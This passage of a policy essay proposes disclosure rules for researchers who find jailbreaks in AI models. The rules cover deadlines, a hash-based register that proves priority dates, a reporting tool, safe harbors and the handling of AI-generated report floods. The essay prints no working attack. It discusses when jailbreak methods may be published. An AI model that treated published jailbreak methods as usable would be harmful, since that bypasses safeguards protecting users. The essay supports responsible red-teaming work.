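| Working method | She may publish this once every developer she notified has fixed the flaw, refused to fix it or ignored her for 45 days, and in any case after 90 days. She gives 14 days' notice first. If attackers are already using the flaw, she may publish after 7 days without notice |
| Credit and bounty | Developers and bounty programs rank her by her priority date, and no program may reject her because she published. She loses her priority if she has not revealed the full report within 120 days |
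| Account and lawsuits | Developers may not sue her or close her account over the testing or the publication. This protection is permanent |
| Exclusions | She may not ask for money in return for silence. The design never protects publishing a method that gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction, or any sexual material involving children |

The public register copies the early notices of Google Project Zero. On November 3, 2026, the team's page listed six flaws still unfixed after their deadlines, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The rest of the list is easier to believe because the team includes Google's failures. An AI register would need similar independence from the developers.

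The rule for vendors that refuse to issue a patch also comes from Google Project Zero. The team publishes the details, marks the flaw "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's answer. It reasons that a flaw the vendor doesn't regard as a security problem needs no secrecy, and it says vendors have assessed its reports more carefully because of this rule.

The ban on asking for money follows HackerOne, which says that research done for extortion is not in good faith. Because the rules set the deadline, if a researcher says she will publish on May 30, the developer could not treat that as a threat.

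A researcher with an excluded method could still reveal the report to an independent panel instead of the public, and the panel would confirm her priority. This wouldn't be possible for sexual material involving children, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

### Proving a date without revealing the finding

Ines needs a public date for a report she can't publish yet. In September 2000, a contributor to Bugtraq, a mailing list for announcing software flaws, worried that people published too early because it was the only way to call "dibs" on a flaw. He wanted something like the services that seal a collector's coin in plastic and engrave the date. Martin Sheppard (2000), a systems administrator, replied that researchers could establish the date themselves by posting a hash of the report.

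A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, a single changed comma produces a completely different one, and working back from the string to the document is practically impossible. Ines would add a long random value, *r*, to the end of her report and publish

H(report ‖ *r*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two texts. When she later releases the report and *r*, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches.

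The random value *r* prevents guessing. Suppose a rival suspects that Ines used one of 10,000 known techniques and described it on a standard form. Without *r*, the rival could hash all 10,000 versions of the form within seconds and look for a match. If *r* consists of 256 random bits, the rival would also have to guess which of about 10⁷⁷ values she used.

*On Cryptographic Mechanisms for the Selective Disclosure of Verifiable Credentials* (2024) describes the same technique for digital credentials. A scheme like this is "hiding" if outsiders can't recover the content from the hash, and "binding" if the author can't swap in different content later.

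Whether a published hash is binding depends on the hash function. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) published a hash that they presented as proof that they already knew who would win. They had prepared twelve documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner. They could do this because they had deliberately chosen MD5, which researchers had broken in 2004. Sheppard had recommended MD5 four years before it was broken.

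Anthropic already uses hashes for flaws that its models find in other people's software, and its public ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company uses a newer function, SHA-3-512, to hash a document that includes the description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. At first, the public sees only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the software's maintainers, and the project's name when the disclosure window closes.

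The date on an entry is only as reliable as whoever recorded it. Anthropic says that its "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A hash on Ines's own website would have the same weakness. Using an outside server doesn't fully solve the problem. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) points out that a dishonest server could help an author backdate an entry, and nobody could tell from a single receipt. Ines should therefore send her hash to the register and to at least one unrelated timestamping service.

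Even a reliable date proves only that her report existed by March 1. It doesn't show that the jailbreak worked, that the developer received the report, that she found the jailbreak herself, or that nobody else found it earlier.

She could also have filed fifty different reports and revealed only the one that turned out to be right. Stevens and his colleagues needed a broken hash function to make one hash match twelve predicted winners, but anyone can file a separate hash for each winner and reveal only the correct one if nobody keeps track of the rest. The register should therefore show how many unrevealed entries each person has. It should also follow Anthropic's rule of never removing a hash, even if the finding is withdrawn.

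### FLARE-AI as a possible registry

The FLARE-AI reporting tool could handle much of the administration of a grace period. Longpre and colleagues based it on their survey of 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organizations and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a US non-profit, had 53. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports.

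Between June and August 2025, the group also consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations, including nine people who worked for AI developers. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found. Researchers generally wanted a shorter form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. The form therefore has up to 30 fields but requires only six, and it shows most questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

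Ines would fill in the form once. FLARE-AI would turn her answers into a file that other organizations' software can read, suggest who should receive it, and send it to the developers, security agencies and databases she selected. She would also indicate at the start whether the report concerned sexual material involving children, and if it did, FLARE-AI would block the report and direct her to the proper authorities.

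The biggest gap for a grace period is that FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of reports, so it can't confirm when Ines filed hers. The form includes a question about her plans to publish, but according to the group's own comparison, FLARE-AI has no pathway for making a flaw public. It also has no rule for deciding who was first and gives researchers no legal protection. The group has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

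The group had good reason not to store reports, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. A register of hashes would largely avoid this problem, since it would contain no working methods to steal. FLARE-AI could compute the hash when it creates the report, then send the register only the hash, the date and the developers' names.

### From report to publication

Suppose Ines's jailbreak works on models from two invented companies, Alder and Birch. Both have agreed to the rules, and Birch pays bounties for jailbreaks. Tomas, another researcher, has never heard of Ines.

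| Date | What happens | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Ines reports to both companies and files her hash | March 1 becomes her priority date, and May 30 the latest date she must wait for |
| March 4 | Birch replies, but Alder sends only an automated receipt | An automated receipt doesn't count as a reply, so Alder's 45 days keep running |
| March 20 | Tomas finds the same jailbreak and reports it to Birch | He ranks second, although Ines has published nothing |
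| April 2 | Birch blocks the jailbreak | Birch checks Ines's report against her hash, pays her the bounty and credits both finders |
| April 10 | Alder writes that it will not fix the jailbreak | Ines may publish the method after 14 days' notice, which she gives that day |
| April 15 | Ines publishes the effects and says that Alder has refused to act | Alder may not close her account |
| April 24 | Ines publishes the method, her original report and the random value | Anyone can confirm that she had the report by March 1 |

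If Alder had never replied, Ines could also have published the method on April 15, provided she had given notice by April 1. If Birch had still been working on a fix, Ines would have had to wait for it until May 30. If she had revealed nothing by June 29, Tomas would have become the first finder.

Protecting Ines against independent finders means that Tomas loses the bounty because of a report he couldn't have read. Birch could reduce his loss by paying him a smaller amount. Tomas could also check the register before starting work, but he would learn only that someone had reported something about Birch's model.

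Alder's customers may have a stronger complaint, because the method becomes public while their model is still vulnerable. The design allows this because otherwise a developer could keep a researcher quiet by refusing to fix anything. The 14 days give Alder time to reconsider and its customers time to add their own filters, but they don't help bystanders.

### Hard cases

The design probably works worst when a flaw has no known fix. Project Zero can keep strict deadlines because vendors nearly always meet them. By July 2025, it had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, or about 4%. That share could be much higher for model weaknesses, and on day 90 the rules would let Ines publish a method that might work for years.

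One remedy is to let the independent panel delay publication of the attack method by 90 days at a time, while the researcher remains free to describe its effects. The panel would have to publish its reasons and end the delay after a year. This would give developers time to train at least one new model without letting them silence the researcher indefinitely.

With open-weight models, Ines needs only the protections for her credit and against lawsuits, but it is less clear whom she should notify. The companies that host the model can protect its users, but telling all of them has risks. Google Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with anyone but the vendor, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Ines should probably send the full report to the developer and a few large hosts, and let the others learn about the effects from her paper.

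An attacker might also use the method after Ines publishes it. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers much, because its reports usually cover only one part of a working attack and the rest takes skill to build. This argument is much weaker for a jailbreak prompt, which may need no further work.

Ines should keep her protection if she followed the rules, because she couldn't plan around a rule that depended on what strangers did later. HackerOne takes a similar view of its safe harbor, which a company can't withdraw retroactively. But Alder and Birch can only give up their own claims. Someone the attacker harmed could still sue Ines, and a prosecutor could still investigate her.

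Finally, a developer might say that Ines was never a researcher. Some of the people behind the 2024 safe harbor proposal wrote in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the main challenge in protecting accounts is telling researchers from attackers. The dated report would help, since few attackers tell a developer what they are doing before being caught.

A hash alone shouldn't count as disclosure, though. An attacker could file one for every jailbreak they used and reveal the jailbreak only if the developer closed their account. The protection should start only when the developer receives the full report.

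The independent panel could settle the remaining disputes. A small precedent is an AI testing event at DEF CON, where an independent panel settled disagreements over the flaws participants reported. A panel for real accounts would have a harder job, and the rules would have to make the developer hand over the relevant logs or lose the dispute.

### Three ways to bind developers

These rules matter only if developers have to follow them. Developers could write the rules into their own terms of service, sign a joint commitment to follow them, or be required to by statute.

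| Route | What it could provide | Whom it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | One company's promise not to sue or close accounts, and its own bounty rules | Anyone who tests a company that has not adopted the terms, and anyone facing a prosecutor |
| Industry commitment | The same register, deadlines and panel for every company that signs | Anyone who tests the models of a company that did not sign, and everyone if a company breaks its promise and nobody can enforce it |
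| Statute | A defense in court, even against developers that never agreed | Researchers whom someone sues in another country, and probably those who lose only credit or a bounty |

Contract terms are the quickest way to introduce a grace period, because a company can adopt them without waiting for its competitors. HackerOne has made such terms harder to abandon by letting only its own staff turn off the AI safe harbor once a company has turned it on. HackerOne also says that protection should apply by default, because requiring a researcher to accept terms when she submits a report leaves it unclear whether her earlier testing is covered. Ines would need default protection because she did all her testing before she reported anything.

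A joint commitment suits the register better, since a shared priority date is useful only if many companies recognize it. But the record of such commitments is discouraging. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), few had kept that promise, and several had said they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them.

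They therefore asked Congress to act, for example by extending the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act's safe harbor for social media research to cover generative AI. They also wanted the Defense Department's bounty program for AI models to cover unsafe behavior as well as security flaws.

Of the three routes, only a statute could bind a company like Alder if it refused to cooperate. But a statute would be a poor way to settle who found a jailbreak first, and Congress is unlikely to tell private companies which flaws deserve a bounty. The most realistic combination is probably a commitment that covers credit and bounties and a statute that covers lawsuits and account bans. Until the statute passed, researchers who tested uncooperative companies' systems would have almost no protection.

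### Vague claims

A researcher could file a hash of one sentence about a broad class of jailbreaks, wait for someone else to do the work, and then claim to have been first. To prevent this, her priority should cover only what a competent reader could reproduce from the report she filed, so filing one sentence would give her almost no priority. HackerOne already expects reports to include a working demonstration or clear steps for reproducing the flaw.

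The panel would still have to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether AI models could find known software bugs again. An answer counted only if it identified the right location, the root cause, how an attacker could trigger the bug, and a plausible impact. GPT-5.5 met this standard in 5 of 18 attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in one. People had to judge the answers because an automatic keyword check couldn't reliably distinguish a match from a different bug in the same file. The panel would have to make similar judgments about jailbreaks, and it would sometimes get them wrong.

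### Floods of machine-written reports

In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty program. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers. Google had warned in March about reports of bugs that didn't exist, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. *MobileCybench* (2026) cites other bounty platforms whose submissions have more than doubled since early 2026.

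A tool that sends one report to dozens of developers could make this much worse. The extra work would fall on developers, and if they stopped reading their mail, every report would reach the 45-day limit by default. The register would not be overloaded, because nobody has to read a hash until its owner reveals the report.

Platforms have responded by making it harder to submit reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists several of their rules. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until it has paid them for a report. Cantina takes a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam.

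Oyama and his co-authors also modeled how such rules affect the company that receives the reports. The rules burden honest researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. In their main example, the number of expert researchers falls from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by 9%, because attackers find more of the serious bugs first. As reading becomes more expensive, the savings from fewer reports eventually outweigh this loss. The companies that would suffer most from an attack are the least likely to benefit.

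These figures come from a model that assumes the company doesn't adjust its bounty. They still suggest that the design should keep filing easy and apply any deposit or limit only to bounty claims. Reviewers can also demand too much proof. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, reviewers wanted evidence that it could have obtained only by carrying out an attack. For jailbreaks, test records with the most harmful parts removed should usually be enough.

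Improving the quality of reports may help more than limiting the number of reporters. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) describes 53 reports of bugs found with AI. People checked the reports before sending them, each report disclosed the use of AI, and a named person had to answer the maintainers' questions. Maintainers accepted 37 and rejected two, and most of the rest had no clear verdict yet. The sample is small and the team was assessing its own process, but FLARE-AI could easily add the same requirements.

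Good reports would still leave developers with a lot to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by November 2, 2026, and knew of patches for only 629. If jailbreak reports arrived at that rate, 90 days would often be too short to fix the flaws.

### Weaker incentives to report privately

The design is meant to encourage private reporting, though companies might object that researchers will stop reporting privately if they can publish the effects at once. As the Bugtraq discussion showed, some people publish early only because they fear losing the credit, and a hash lets them establish a date without publishing. A researcher who wants the full protection also has to send a private report.

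The late-filing rule is more open to this criticism because it lets somebody publish first and tell the developer up to two weeks later. Some people who would otherwise have reported first will use it. The harm should be limited because the rule protects only publishing a vulnerability's effects, so a researcher who posted a working prompt without warning would get no protection.

A company that now pays researchers for silence might also close its bounty program if it could no longer require that silence. Partly for this reason, the design leaves existing non-disclosure agreements in force, so the best-paid jailbreak researchers would gain the least from the grace period.

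### Would a plain safe harbor be enough?

A much simpler rule would bar developers from suing or banning a good-faith researcher who reports a flaw, waits 90 days and then publishes. It would need no register, hashes or priority dates, and companies would find it much easier to adopt. It would remove most of the risk Ines faces and would probably be enough for most researchers.

The longer design helps in a few situations. It lets Ines warn people about the effects in April instead of waiting until May 30. It gives her a claim to a bounty that a stranger could otherwise collect, although this matters little while the large developers exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public programs. It also gives her proof of what she had found by March 1, in case a famous lab publishes the same jailbreak in May.

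Only the bounty claim needs every part of the design. One sentence in a plain safe harbor could give researchers permission to publish the effects, and Ines can already post a hash without asking anyone. Developers should therefore probably start with a plain safe harbor that includes this sentence, and FLARE-AI or a similar service could offer the register as an option. Ranking finders by date could wait until more companies pay for jailbreaks that researchers are free to publish.
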